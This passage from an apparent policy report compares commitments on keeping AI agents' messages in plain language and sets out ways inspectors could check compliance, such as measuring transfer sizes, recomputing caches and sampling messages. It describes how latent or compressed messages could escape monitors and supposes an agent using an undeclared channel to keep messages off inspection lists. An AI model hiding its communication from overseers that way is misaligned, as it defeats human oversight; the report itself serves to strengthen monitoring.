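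The table compares the main commitments and proposals.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Does it cover messages between agents? | How could someone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper | No, it makes recommendations | No, it concerns a model's own reasoning | Compare published monitorability results |
| OpenAI's limit on lost monitorability | Only as the company's own promise, without a figure | Partly, because its monitors also read agents' outputs | Let outsiders repeat the tests against a stated limit |
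| Anthropic's constitution | It guides the training of the company's models | Yes, it covers what they say and why | Test the models and read their messages |
| Microsoft's draft code | Not yet, and only for its own models | Yes, it bans neuralese | Inspect the software that connects agents |
| White House Accord | No, it is voluntary | Not specifically | Outside auditors could examine internal controls |
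| Microsoft's December report | No, it proposes laws | Indirectly, through monitoring and records | Government tests and independently verifiable records |

None of these measures currently legally requires developers to keep agents' messages in plain language or send them through a hub. The measures that address messages most directly, from Anthropic and Microsoft, are rules each company wrote for its own models and can revise.

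### Checking compliance

Testing a model before its release cannot show whether its agents will communicate in plain language, because the same model can exchange text in one product and caches in another. LatentMAS lets a model switch from text to caches without extra training. Inspectors would have to examine running systems, and check them again after the developer changes them.

One simple check is to measure how much data passes between agents. A message of 500 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes as text, while the caches in *When Latent Agents Lie* averaged about 72 megabytes. Compressed latent messages are harder to spot, because eight hidden states of 4,096 16-bit numbers take up only about 66 kilobytes, which is comparable to a long document. Large transfers can also be legitimate, since AI services often process a prompt on one machine and send its cache to another to write the answer.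 Inspectors would have to find out where a cache came from before treating the transfer as a violation.

Inspectors could recompute the cache from the logged text and compare the result with what the receiver got. Small differences are normal, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. A large difference would suggest that the cache contained something the text did not. For this check, the developer would have to store a short fingerprint of each cache and give inspectors secure access to the model.

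Inspectors could check a random sample of messages instead of every one, and calculate its size the same way a developer calculates how many tests a translator needs. If 5% of messages break the rule, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only 0.5% do, the same chance requires 598 messages. This assumes that the comparison recognises every violation in the sample and that the sample comes from a complete list of messages. A developer or an agent with an undeclared channel could leave the most important messages off the list, so inspectors also need records from the network itself and tests of whether supposedly separate agents can reach each other.

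Developers have sometimes given outsiders this kind of access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR's investigators read internal records on its premises. In another case, OpenAI accidentally graded models' chains of thought during training, which it tries to avoid. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed the company's evidence on whether this had damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with its analysis. Outsiders can therefore examine sensitive evidence without the developer publishing it. But both reviews covered problems that had already occurred, and a company that chooses when to invite reviewers may not invite them when it has something to hide.

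The less access inspectors have, the larger the fine has to be. Suppose they have a 95% chance of finding a violation in any system they examine. If they examine every system, a fine of just over 2.1 is enough to reverse the choice in the illustrative game. If they can examine only one system in ten, chosen at random, the chance of detection falls to 9.5% and the fine has to exceed 21. If a developer can keep its internal research out of the inspection, no fine will deter it from dropping plain language there.
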